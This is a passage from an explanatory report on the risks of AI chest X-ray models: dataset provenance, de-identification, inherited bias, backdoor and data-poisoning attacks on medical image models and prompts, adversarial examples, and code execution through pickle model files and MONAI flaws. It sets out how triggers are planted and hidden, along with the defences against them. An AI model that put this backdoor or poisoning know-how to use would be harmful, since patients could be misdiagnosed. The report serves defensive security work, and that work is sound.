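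The evidence for differences by age is better. Sourget and colleagues found larger gaps between age groups than between sexes or races, although they had too few Asian patients and young adults to be sure about those groups. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 in all three datasets tested, and better on men than on women. The groups with the poorest results tended to have the fewest training images. A hospital that mainly treats elderly patients would therefore want the model's documentation to include a line giving the ages of patients in the training data.

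### How public datasets lose their history

Even a well-documented dataset can lose its documentation when people copy it. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) examined medical imaging datasets on Hugging Face and Kaggle, a site where users share data and compete to build models. It found vague licences, duplicates and missing metadata. In one example from the paper's slides, a 38-gigabyte dataset had turned into 640 datasets totalling 2.35 terabytes by May 2024. They average less than 4 gigabytes each, so most must be partial or compressed versions. Kaggle gives datasets a usability score, and an uploader could get a high one after describing the data's provenance as "uses internet sources".

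A copy can also lose the conditions attached to the original. Researchers who want the images in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) must sign an agreement not to share them or try to identify patients. If someone reposted the images on an open site, people could download them without signing the agreement.

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for models from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic that diagnosed the disease or predicted its course from chest films or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, examined 61 in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

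Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison films from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five. A model trained on those films and on films of adults with COVID-19 could do well just by telling children from adults. Many papers did not mention the children's ages, and many misnamed the dataset because someone had reposted it on Kaggle.

Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. The maker of one such collection combined several sources without realising that one of them already contained another. In one of the 61 papers, the researchers claimed to have tested their model on outside data, but the test dataset included both of the datasets they had trained it on. Their result was therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on new patients.

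Mixing sources also creates the kind of shortcut that Zech and colleagues found. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which Maguolo and colleagues removed the lungs from the films. A model could still identify which dataset a film came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and nearly 1.

The same carelessness occurs outside imaging. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes 124 published papers that relied on two Kaggle datasets with thousands of duplicated patient records. When the researchers who found the problem raised it, an author of one of the papers replied with a list of 25 others that had used the same data.

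### Whether anyone had permission

In 2026 Kaggle took down another stroke dataset after a Canadian dental journal complained about copyright. One image showed a girl whose consent had covered publication in the journal. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, the journal article's authors had not expected the image to spread across the internet. A provenance record therefore needs to include where the data came from and the permission for each use.

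Companies that collect far more scans often remove patients' identities from them instead of asking for consent. In September 2024 Australian media reported that I-MED, the country's largest medical imaging network, had shared patients' scans with an AI developer. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy, began inquiries the next day.

OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published in July 2025, found that I-MED had given Annalise.ai fewer than 30 million imaging studies and a similar number of reports between April 2020 and January 2022. The studies included X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds. Annalise.ai was then a joint venture between I-MED and the AI company Harrison.ai, which now owns it outright. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent. It argued that it did not have to, because it had de-identified the data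 and Australian privacy law covers only information about people who are reasonably identifiable.

I-MED had replaced names and patient numbers with scrambled codes, moved dates by a random amount, grouped unusual values together, and blacked out text on the scans and near their edges. Its contract banned Annalise.ai from identifying patients or passing the data on. Personal information still got through in a very small number of cases. Annalise.ai reported these, and the data was then deleted or de-identified.

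The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, concluded that the remaining risk of identifying someone was low enough that the data no longer counted as personal information, and closed the inquiries without further action. Kind called the case an example of good privacy practice. But the report says that it does not endorse I-MED's conduct and that the Commissioner could still open an investigation.

Harrison.ai states in its *Data Privacy FAQs* that the data it receives "cannot be re-identified", but the regulator, OAIC, found that I-MED's steps could not entirely remove the risk of re-identification. A hospital that buys the product should use OAIC's wording in its own records.

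The decision also does not specify which patients' scans were used to train the product. InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* reports that Annalise.ai's software was trained on more than 800,000 images, a small fraction of what I-MED shared. A buyer would still have to ask how the developer selected those images and how many came from elderly patients.

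A model's training data can still be checked after de-identification. If the same patient always gets the same code, a developer can keep that patient's films together without knowing who the patient is. Blacking out text near the edge of a film also removes lettering that a model might use as a shortcut.

### Whether local fine-tuning removes inherited faults

Experiments on general image models suggest that fine-tuning on the example hospital's own 20,000 films would not by itself remove biases the model had inherited. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases from pre-training tended to survive fine-tuning, even when the new data did not contain them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models inherit bias, but they could correct it with fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data,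 often with almost no loss of performance. These results are compatible, because the correction depends on choosing data that counteracts the bias. Someone has to know what the bias is before they can choose that data.

In medical imaging, the choice of pre-trained model still matters after fine-tuning. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared networks pre-trained on everyday photographs with networks pre-trained on medical scans. The two groups were about equally accurate on chest X-rays and CT scans, but the networks pre-trained on photographs relied much more on shortcuts. A hospital that compared only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either.

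*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) describes a possible shortcut that remained after fine-tuning. In a network pre-trained on photographs, one component gave far more weight to the top-left corner than to the lungs on 123 of 200 chest films. The corner often contained text. After the whole network was fine-tuned, the component still did this on 121 of the 123 films.

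It is less clear that this does any harm. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the component in a chest X-ray classifier, 5% of the classifier's answers changed, and films where the component focused on the corner were no more affected than the rest. They think other parts of the network carry the same information, but the result would be the same if the corner text hardly influenced the diagnosis.

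Fine-tuning can strengthen a shortcut. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), which used eye images, fine-tuning on a small dataset where age and disease were closely linked more than doubled a measure of the model's reliance on age, while accuracy stayed about the same. On a larger dataset with a weaker link, accuracy improved and reliance on age did not increase. The results do not show whether the size of the dataset or the strength of the link made the difference.

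The method of adaptation also affects bias. Glocker and colleagues expect a classifier on fixed embeddings to carry over more bias than full fine-tuning. Sourget and colleagues cite a study by Fay and colleagues in which MedImageInsight had smaller gaps between patient groups on pneumonia after LoRA fine-tuning than with a simple classifier on its embeddings.

Cropping X-rays to a box around the lungs is one remedy that requires no knowledge of the model's history. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) found that it can reduce a model's use of race as a shortcut without making the model less accurate. Cropping should also remove much of the lettering in the corners, but it would not remove a chest drain, because the drain runs into the chest.

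Fine-tuning on local films would not necessarily correct the drain shortcut either, because doctors at the example hospital also treat collapsed lungs with drains. If 1% of its 20,000 films show a collapsed lung, and 150 of those 200 also show a drain, fine-tuning will mostly reinforce the shortcut. Someone would have to mark which films show drains, then either give the 50 films without drains more weight in training or find more like them.

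## Hidden behaviour planted in a model or in local training data

Someone can also plant a shortcut on purpose. They put a small mark on some films of sick patients, label those films "normal", and train a model on them and thousands of untouched films. The model learns to associate the mark with "normal", which makes the mark the trigger of a backdoor.

Researchers could find the chest-drain shortcut because drains are common. But an attacker can choose a trigger that never appears in ordinary films, so people using the model normally have no reason to look for it.

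### Why clean accuracy misses a backdoor

Training reduces a model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer for a film moves away from the label. Backdoor training makes two sums small at once. In slightly simpler notation than *BAPLe++* uses, the objective is:

minimise Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(B(x)), t)

The first sum runs over clean films, where f(x) is the model's answer to film x, y is the correct label, and L is the loss. The second sum runs over the altered films, where B(x) is film x with the trigger added and t is the attacker's chosen answer.

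A hospital's test estimates only the first sum. If two models each read 900 of 1,000 ordinary films correctly, both have a clean accuracy of 90%, even if one of them answers "normal" whenever a film contains the trigger. Testing them on another 10,000 ordinary films would not tell them apart, because none of those films contains the trigger either.

Researchers measure an attack's success rate by adding the trigger to test films and counting how often the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. They leave out films for which that answer would be correct anyway. Only someone who knows the trigger can calculate this rate.

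A backdoor can reach a hospital in two ways. A model, adapter or prompt from outside may already contain one, which is a failure of provenance. Or someone with write access may alter the hospital's own films or labels before training, which is a failure of access control. (An outsider could also design weights that capture patient data during fine-tuning, but that threatens privacy rather than diagnosis.)

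### A chest model that arrives already altered

MedCLIP is an image-and-text model for chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on unpaired data because many medical datasets have images without reports or reports without images. Training can match a film labelled "pneumonia" with any text that describes pneumonia. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* that this multiplies labelling errors, because one mislabelled film goes with many wrong texts.

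Jin and colleagues imagined an attacker who downloads the public model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result to a library such as Hugging Face. To build the backdoor, they first changed the model so that films with the trigger got unusual embeddings while clean films kept their original ones. They then fine-tuned it on data that included some mislabelled films with the trigger.

With a small square as the trigger, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of films in a COVID-19 dataset, and accuracy on films without the trigger was about 80%. On a pneumonia dataset, a similar square worked on only 63% of films with one type of image network and 47% with another, a weak result for a model with only two possible answers. A fainter change spread across the whole film succeeded at least 99% of the time on both datasets.

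A third dataset, MIMIC, gives the clearest comparison with the unaltered model. There the researchers used only the first stage of the attack and aimed to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular one. MedCLIP's accuracy on clean films was 55% before the attack and about 54% after it. On films with the trigger, accuracy fell to about 21% or 13%, depending on the trigger type.

The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of data altered in this attack: 0.05% in the abstract, 0.5% in the results and 5% in the conclusion. Its appendix lists proportions of 0.05 to 0.2, which would be 5% to 20%. The largest of these values is 400 times the smallest, so a hospital cannot use the paper to judge how many altered films such an attack would need.

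A good provenance record would expose this particular attack, because the altered model's digital fingerprint would not match that of the file MedCLIP's developers published.

### Prompts that contain a backdoor

An attacker who lacks the resources to retrain a whole model can put a backdoor in a prompt. Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) were the first to do this with medical foundation models, in *BAPLe*. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the prompt and part of the trigger, using 32 images per class and altering roughly one image in twenty.

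In tests of two models on three sets of chest films, the attack succeeded 96.5% to 100% of the time. In five of the six tests, accuracy on unaltered films stayed within four percentage points of that of a prompt without the backdoor. In the sixth, MedCLIP on MIMIC films, it dropped from 58.5% to 47.2%. Someone with both prompts would notice the difference, but a hospital that had received only the backdoored one might conclude that the task was hard.

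The task was hard for these models. BioMedCLIP, the second chest model, got only 35.1% of the MIMIC films right with a benign prompt. No hospital would use a model that inaccurate, so an attack on it is weaker evidence about the models hospitals would use.

The other two models read histopathology images, which are microscope pictures of tissue. On one tissue dataset, altering eight of the 288 images was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. Hanif and colleagues also found that, on this dataset, the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time when they altered 1% of the images and 95.2% of the time when they altered 3%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91%.

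*BAPLe++*, by a group that includes several of the same researchers, repeated the attack on the same four models and six datasets. The attack succeeded on 99.1% to 100% of chest films and 82.0% to 98.2% of tissue images. The new questions were whether a bad prompt also works in a model it was not made for and whether a hospital can repair one.

To answer the first question, the researchers moved a prompt and its trigger unchanged from one model to another and compared its success with that of an attack trained directly on the second model. On chest films, a backdoor moved from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP lost less than ten percentage points, but one moved in the opposite direction lost far more. The two tissue models were about equally vulnerable to each other's backdoors, though the results varied by dataset. On one tissue dataset, the transferred backdoor worked almost perfectly even though the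 prompt's clean accuracy had fallen substantially. A hospital would probably reject that prompt for its poor accuracy without discovering the backdoor.

The repair, called DePLe, keeps the suspect prompt as a reference and trains a new one on a small set of clean, labelled images. Training favours correct answers, as usual, but it also favours moving the text embedding of each class away from the one the suspect prompt produces. In symbols, it minimises the clean loss minus that distance. The results for chest films were mixed:

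| Model and chest dataset | Attack success before repair | After repair | Clean accuracy before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 99.6% | 5.1% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 99.5% | 33.4% | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.1% | 19.2% | 47.2% | 50.5% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 100% | 54.4% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 99.9% | 30.8% | 63.6% | 57.7% |
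| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.6% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 35.9% |

Some of the attacker's answers that remain after repair may be ordinary errors. On RSNA18, the repaired prompts misclassified 32% and 42% of clean films, so ordinary error could explain why about a third of films with a trigger still get the attacker's answer. It cannot explain BioMedCLIP's result on the COVID films, where the repaired prompt misclassified only 17% of clean films but gave the attacker's answer on 54% of films with the trigger.

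On tissue images, DePLe cut the success rate to between 21.2% and 66.6%, and clean accuracy rose in all six tests, by up to seven points.

DePLe needs labelled images that the hospital trusts. A hospital that has them could instead discard the suspect prompt and train a new one from scratch. *BAPLe++* reports that DePLe gave better clean accuracy than plain retraining in some tests, but it compares how well DePLe suppresses the hidden behaviour only with the results of four image filters, such as blurring and compression. Until someone makes that comparison with retraining, discarding the prompt looks like the safer choice.

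### A backdoor that works only after adaptation

Training a new prompt does not protect against a backdoor in the base model. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that works only when the user has adapted the model by prompt learning and the image contains the trigger.

The prompt in this case is a border of pixels around the image instead of a row of text vectors. The attacker first trains a prompt on images like those the future user will have, then adjusts the base model so that, with this prompt in place, it reads clean images correctly and misreads images with the trigger. The attacker repeats both steps and publishes the base model. The backdoor begins to work once the user trains a prompt, even though the user's data is clean and nobody interferes with the training.

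Yang and colleagues tested the attack on images of everyday objects, house numbers and satellite views, but not on medical images. With ResNet50, a standard network, the attack succeeded 97% to 99% of the time. Before adaptation, the trigger had no measurable effect. In one test, an altered model gave the attacker's label to 0.10% of images with the trigger, the same rate as an unaltered model. Someone who examined the downloaded model before adapting it would therefore see normal behaviour.

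The altered model can be more accurate than an unaltered one. After adaptation, the altered ResNet50 correctly classified 91.0% of ordinary images of everyday objects, compared with 51.6% for the unaltered version, because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. A hospital that tries several base models and keeps the most accurate could therefore choose the one with the backdoor. Accuracy on the model's original task fell from 76.2% to 72.0%, which could be a warning sign, but few hospitals would repeat a publisher's benchmark on photographs.

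For the attack to work, the attacker has to know roughly what the user will do with the model. Preparing the attack with a different but similar set of photographs still gave a 97.6% success rate. Preparing it with pictures of faces gave 79%, but the adapted model got only 11.5% of ordinary images right, so any user would have rejected it. The user also has to follow the publisher's instructions for matching the model's old labels to the new ones. Yang and colleagues left image-and-text models such as CLIP, which hospitals would adapt with text prompts, for future work.

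Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone as a laboratory demonstration with no known use in deployed systems, and attributes the risk mainly to models from unverified sources. The source matters because a matching fingerprint offers no protection when the publisher is the attacker.

### Films and labels altered inside the hospital

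Anyone who can change the example hospital's exported films or label spreadsheet can try to plant a backdoor without altering the downloaded model.

Researchers were testing hidden triggers in chest X-ray classifiers by about 2021. Early experiments used models that classify several findings on each film, and showed that heat maps of the image areas behind an answer could reveal the trigger. Lee (2025), in *Gradual poisoning of a chest x-ray convolutional neural network*, also combined poisoning with such explanation methods, but introduced the poisoning gradually.

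*Poisoned Lung* (2026), an executive master's thesis from Aalborg University, tested three kinds of backdoor trigger on the NIH's public chest X-rays: a small patch, a slight warping of the image, and a change to its fine texture. The students could plant backdoors while the models' overall performance stayed high. As a defence, they shrank each image and padded its edges, which stopped only some of the attacks.

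*BAPLe* has the most useful numbers on full fine-tuning with altered chest films, although its training sets were tiny. For comparison with their own attack, Hanif and colleagues altered about one image in twenty, using three older kinds of trigger, and fine-tuned all the weights. The success rate of these older attacks on chest films ranged from 41% to 95%. They suggest that the large networks overfitted the few training images. If so, the results would be weak evidence about a hospital with thousands of films.

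A trigger does not have to look artificial. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) searched a public collection of skin photographs for possible natural triggers and found rulers, date stamps and pen marks. They took all 335 photographs with pen marks, 294 of which showed harmless lesions, and labelled every one malignant. An attacker doing this would only need to change the labels. In another test, they changed the black background of brain scans too slightly for a person to see, and the attack worked every time on three different networks.

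They conclude that altering as little as 10% of the training data is enough. They took that figure from earlier work and did not test smaller shares, so the minimum may be lower.

Correct labels do not guarantee clean data either. *X-Mark* (2026) describes a way to alter chest films, without changing their labels, so that any model trained on them responds in a recognisable way. The method is meant to help dataset owners show that someone used their data without permission. In tests on CheXpert films, it detected the response every time. An attacker could presumably use the same principle, and a radiologist who compared each label with its film would find nothing wrong.

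*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026) gives the broadest warning. It reviews 41 security studies and uses them to construct eight hypothetical attack scenarios. The researchers did not attack any real system, and they relied on expert judgement to estimate how long an attack would go unnoticed.

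Two of the scenarios match the two routes into the example hospital. In the first, an insider with access to the PACS adds 250 to 300 altered images to a training set of a million, causing a pneumonia detector to miss the disease in certain groups of patients. Abtahi and colleagues think staff would need six to twelve months to notice, because the errors would look like familiar inequalities in care. In the second, someone plants a backdoor in a supplier's foundation model during pre-training, and 50 to 200 institutions inherit it. The recommended defences are mainly checks on incoming images for the first scenario and records of where a model came from for the second.

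The review claims that 100 to 500 altered samples are enough to plant hidden behaviour, however large the training set is. If so, a hospital could not protect itself by collecting more films. But the evidence that the number of altered samples matters, rather than their share of the training set, comes largely from a 2025 study of language models and 2019 work on general image recognition. No chest X-ray experiment in the review tests this. The claim is plausible, since a model trained on a few hundred examples of the same odd pattern may learn it regardless of the other data, but it is an extrapolation to say that 250 altered films in a million would be enough.

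Abtahi and colleagues argue more convincingly that building a model in-house gives no protection by itself. An insider can alter the data for a hospital's own model as easily as the data for a commercial one, and the hospital probably has fewer security specialists than a large supplier. They propose running several dissimilar models and looking for patterns in the models' disagreements, but say nobody has yet validated this in practice.

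### Twenty-five films among 5,000

Suppose the example hospital fine-tunes its model on 5,000 of its films, 2,000 of them abnormal. Someone with write access adds a trigger to 25 of the abnormal films (0.5% of all 5,000) and changes their labels to "normal".

The hospital sets aside 1,000 films at random for testing. On average, 20 of the altered films end up in the training set and five in the test set. If the model learns the trigger, it will label those five "normal", and the test will count all five as correct because their test labels are also falsely "normal". The backdoor would then raise the measured accuracy by up to half a percentage point.

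Checking the labels by hand would take a lot of work. A radiologist who re-reads 100 random films has about a 40% chance of finding even one altered film. For a 95% chance, they would have to re-read about 560. If the labelling software also got 3% of the other labels wrong, those 560 films would contain about 17 ordinary errors and three planted ones. To detect the tampering, the radiologist would have to notice that three of the 20 mislabelled films had something else in common.

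Saving a read-only copy of the labels as soon as the software produces them, and comparing it with the spreadsheet just before training, takes much less work. A computer would list all 25 changed cells in seconds. Fingerprints of the image files would reveal the added triggers in the same way, if the hospital recorded them before anyone tampered with the films.

It is unclear whether altering 25 films would be enough to plant a backdoor. Eight images were enough in the prompt-learning test on tissue, but they made up nearly 3% of a very small training set. The chest experiments with full fine-tuning altered one image in twenty, which would be 250 films here. Abtahi and colleagues put the minimum at about 100. So 25 may well be too few for full fine-tuning, but an insider with enough access to alter that many could usually alter 250.

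The same person could do more predictable damage without a trigger. If 1% of the films show a collapsed lung, the hospital has only 50 examples, and relabelling 25 of them as "normal" would corrupt half. The model would probably miss more collapsed lungs, but its overall accuracy would hardly change because so few of the films show one. If the test set also contained false labels, some of the misses would be counted as correct. For a rare finding, the share of that finding's films that are mislabelled matters more than the share of the whole dataset.

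### Altering the film instead of the model

An attacker can also alter a film on its way to the model, without changing the model or its training data. The altered image, called an adversarial example, contains changes calculated to push the model towards a wrong answer, and these can be too faint for a radiologist to see. An attacker usually has to calculate the changes separately for each film, whereas the same backdoor trigger works on many films.

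An attacker may not need the hospital's own model, because changes calculated on one network can fool another. *BAPLe++* describes this effect as well studied in general image models. If the hospital fine-tuned a public model, the attacker can download the same base and practise on it. Light fine-tuning may leave the two models much alike, so changes that fool one are more likely to fool the other. Choosing a public model for its well-documented provenance may therefore make this kind of attack easier. A model that the supplier keeps behind an interface is harder to practise on.

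Adversarial examples are a problem of access control in daily use. Provenance records and training logs would not show them, because the attacker changes the image and leaves the model intact. Hospitals can protect against them by limiting who can change an image between the X-ray machine and the model.

### Access, fine-tuning and easier crimes

Anyone able to put an artificial trigger on a film has easier ways to cause harm, but this objection does not apply to marks that images already carry, such as the pen marks in the skin photographs. The insider that Abtahi and colleagues imagine cannot tamper with the system in use, so the trigger has to be something that patients' films already show.

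However, a trigger that occurs naturally is easier to find, because it also occurs on the films in a local test, and the model will get those films wrong. The hospital would notice the errors if the mark were common enough and someone compared results for films with and without it. An attacker therefore has to choose between a trigger that requires access while the model is in use and one that ordinary testing might reveal.

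A second objection is that full fine-tuning may remove a backdoor that came with the model. Fine-tuning reduces errors on the hospital's own films, but if none of them contains the trigger, it doesn't directly correct the model's response to that trigger. The backdoor weakens only if other changes to the model happen to disrupt it, which may be why published results conflict.

*BadBone* is the closest test on images. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their altered ResNet50 on 50,000 clean images, then applied a second step designed to remove backdoors. The attack succeeded 98.7% of the time before this treatment and 99.1% after it, while accuracy on everyday objects fell from 91.0% to 81.7%. But they fine-tuned on images from the model's original task. A hospital that trains every weight on chest films for a new task might disturb the backdoor more, and whether the backdoor would survive in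 chest models is still an open question.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how the hospital adapts the model. A backdoor in a prompt disappears if the hospital stops using that prompt and fine-tunes the model without it. If the hospital instead trains a small classifier on fixed embeddings, every weight of the base model stays unchanged, including any that produce a backdoor.

The last objection is that criminals have easier options. Ransomware brings in money quickly, while a backdoor in a chest X-ray model brings in none by itself. Most potential attackers lack a reason to plant one. Abtahi and colleagues list possible motives, such as sabotaging a competitor or harming a particular group of patients, but offer no evidence that anyone has acted on them. Computing power is not much of an obstacle, since the BadBone attack took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor.

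This objection is persuasive for an insider who would have to design an elaborate trigger, because someone with write access to the reading list can already delay a diagnosis without training anything. It is weaker for a model in a public library, where one altered file could reach hospitals that the attacker could never break into. It hardly applies to plain label tampering, which takes a few minutes and no knowledge of machine learning. A hospital that doubts the threat from sophisticated attackers therefore still has reason to restrict who can edit the label spreadsheet. This would also prevent accidents, such as a colleague sorting one column and not the others.

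## Unsafe model files, and what signatures and inventories prove

A model file can do harm as soon as someone opens it, whereas a backdoor has no effect until the model analyzes an X-ray. In some common formats, the file contains both the model's weights and instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the file. The data scientist at the example hospital probably thought the download contained only numbers.

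### How opening a file can run code

A model in use is a software object in the computer's memory, made of layers, settings and weights. Saving the model turns this object into a file, and deserialisation turns the file back into a working object. Most researchers build image models in the programming language Python, whose standard format for storing objects is pickle.

A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding a saved object, such as creating an empty list, adding a number to it, or looking up a function by name and calling it with certain values. An ordinary model file uses such calls to rebuild its tables of weights. But a file can call almost any function Python can reach, including one that runs an operating system command. A programmer posting as coldwaterq, in *Remove Pickle usage to improve security of Monai*, calls pickle "effectively fully functional python code".

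The command runs while the file is loading, so inspecting the loaded object is too late. It runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file. The file can still produce a working model, so that person may never notice anything wrong.

At the example hospital, the data scientist's account can read the 20,000 exported films and edit the spreadsheet of labels. Code hidden in the downloaded file would have the same access and could send the films to an outside server, change labels before training or replace "chest_final" with another model. If the data scientist had saved the export account's password in a script, the code could use it to search the whole PACS. Restricting who can open the films would not prevent their theft, because the code would run under an account that has permission.

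### Five flaws in MONAI

MONAI (Medical Open Network for AI) is a widely used free toolkit for training models on medical images. Its maintainers disclosed three flaws in September 2025, each rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and more followed in 2026.

| Flaw | Affected versions | What exposes a user | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-58755 | Up to 1.5.0 | Unpacking a malicious zip file downloaded as a model | 1.5.1 |
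| CVE-2025-58756 | Up to 1.5.0 | Loading a malicious checkpoint (a saved model) | 1.5.1 |
| CVE-2025-58757 | Up to 1.5.0 | Loading untrusted data that contains a pickle | 1.5.1 |
| CVE-2026-21851 | Up to 1.5.1 | Downloading a model from a private repository that an attacker controls | 1.5.2 |
| CVE-2026-100846 | Probably all before 1.6.0 | Loading a malicious file saved by the Auto3DSeg tool | Probably 1.6.0 |

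CVE-2025-58756 is the closest match to what the example hospital did. MONAI's programmers had turned on a safe loading mode in one part of the toolkit but not in others, including code that loads checkpoints. OSV's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, notes that people commonly load pre-trained models from other platforms to save training time and cost. The original advisory, in GCVE's *GHSA-6VM5-6JV9-RJPJ* (2025), gives Hugging Face as an example.

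The second deserialisation flaw, CVE-2025-58757, is easier to trigger by accident. According to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2025-58757 Detail*, 2025), a MONAI function automatically deserialises data entries whose names end in a certain suffix. Someone could therefore load a pickle without knowing that the data contained one.

CVE-2025-58755 is a path traversal flaw in MONAI, which lets a file be written outside the folder where it belongs. The name stored for each file in a zip archive can include a path to another folder, and MONAI followed that path when unpacking a download. GCVE's advisory *GHSA-x6ww-pf9m-m73m* warns that an attacker could use this to add login keys, overwrite a user's files or plant something that runs when the computer starts.

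The severity scores are only a rough guide to these differences. OSV scored the checkpoint flaw as needing no user action, although someone has to load the file. It scored the flaw in *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) as needing user action, yet both scores are 8.8.

Information about fixes can also be out of date. NVD's entry still has its original text, which lists no known fixed version, but MONAI's *What’s new in 1.5.1* lists fixes for all three advisories. A hospital that relied on the government database alone might conclude that it had to wait for a fix.

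The path traversal flaw reappeared in January 2026 as CVE-2026-21851, this time in the function that downloads models from private areas of NGC, NVIDIA's software catalogue. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1678* (2026) describes it as an apparent oversight, because similar functions in MONAI already checked where each file would go. It rates the flaw 5.3, since the user has to download from a private repository the attacker controls. MONAI's *What’s new in 1.5.2* reports the fix.

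The record for CVE-2026-100846 is less detailed. vuln.today's *Monai CVE-2025-58756* (2025), a page that also lists newer MONAI flaws, dates it to 27 September 2026 and rates it 8.8. The page places the flaw in an Auto3DSeg file. Auto3DSeg automates the training of models that outline organs or tumours in scans, so a hospital that only classifies chest films may never use it.

An earlier advisory concerns the same file, and probably the same flaw. The advisory, reproduced in Kodem's *GHSA-QXQ5-QHX6-94QW*, states that the project had announced a fix in version 1.5.2 but never made it, and that nobody had changed the file since July 2024. The code checked the stored object only after deserialising it. MONAI's *What's new in 1.6.0* describes the actual repair. Auto3DSeg now saves its files as JSON, a text format that holds data but no instructions for running functions. Users can still turn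 pickle back on with a setting.

Version 1.6.0 also fixed a flaw that allowed attacks through image files. SecureLayer7's *MONAI NumpyReader Unsafe Deserialization via allow_pickle=True* explains that MONAI's reader for .npy and .npz files, which store arrays of numbers, accepted pickles inside them. An attacker could put such a file in a shared dataset, so even a hospital that built its own model from scratch could have been at risk.

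Upgrading to MONAI 1.6.0 is not enough, because six of the ten MONAI flaws from September and October 2026 that vuln.today lists affect that version. One lets a malicious bundle (MONAI's package of a model and its settings) run code when someone loads it. An attacker can exploit another by altering only the bundle's metadata, so the weights could be harmless. The entry for one of the six gives 1.6.1 as the fixed version. Someone setting up the example hospital's workstation should therefore check the project's current advisories before choosing a version.

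### Attacks on real users

There seem to be no public reports of anyone exploiting the five flaws in the table against a real user. For CVE-2025-58756, vuln.today lists public exploit code but no active threat, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, does not include the flaw in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

Attackers did exploit MONAI Label, a separate program from the same project. Research teams use it to label scans and train models, and the example hospital might install it to mark which films show a chest drain. In September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to find a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label and take over a university's server. Amazon's security researchers reconstructed the attack after finding the hackers' control panel exposed on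 the internet with no password.

The flaw was in how MONAI Label stored uploaded images. By default the server required no login, and it did not check that an upload stayed in its folder. The agents could write files to the server after about 11 minutes. In a later session they planted a file that Python runs whenever it starts, then used MONAI Label's training feature to start Python. This gave them root access, or full control of the machine. They would have had less control if the university had run the program under a restricted account.

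The same hackers had less success elsewhere. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that one attempt failed after 148 actions over 16 hours. In another, the agents tried more than 30,000 combinations of login details over six hours without getting in. These failures suggest that requiring a login on MONAI Label would have helped, although it would not have repaired the flaw.

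The maintainers corrected the source code on 19 October, but on 21 November The Hacker News found that users still had no corrected release to install. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the flaw was on CISA's list by 24 November. On 26 November, Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) advised users to upgrade to version 0.8.8, but the automated summary in Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) gives 0.8.6 as the fixed version. Users who install the newest release don't need to decide which is right.

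In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickle files connected the user's computer to an attacker's. The files were compressed in an unusual way, and Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them. They were also damaged, so loading them ended in an error, but only after the harmful instructions had run. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an active attack.

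In May 2025 the same company found three packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, that posed as tools for Alibaba's AI services. Model files in the packages contained hidden code for stealing information. Neither case had an apparent connection to medicine. The MONAI Label attack did reach medical imaging software, but the hackers had told their agents to get access to particular university servers and may not have cared what the software was for.

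### Safer formats and safer places to open files

A weights-only format contains no instructions for a computer to run. In safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, a file begins with a list of the tables it contains, their sizes and where each one starts, and the rest of the file is numbers. The file names no functions for a program to look up or call, so a correctly written reader cannot run code from it.

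This guarantee covers only the weights file. Many models also come with Python code that defines their layers, and running that code is as risky as running any other program from an unknown source. The MONAI flaw involving bundle metadata shows that even a settings file can be dangerous if the software executes part of it.

Restricted loading keeps the pickle format but allows only a short list of functions needed to rebuild the weights. If the file calls any other function, loading stops. PyTorch, the library MONAI is built on, has used this mode by default since version 2.6 in early 2025. The same release fixed a flaw that had let malicious files run code even in restricted mode.

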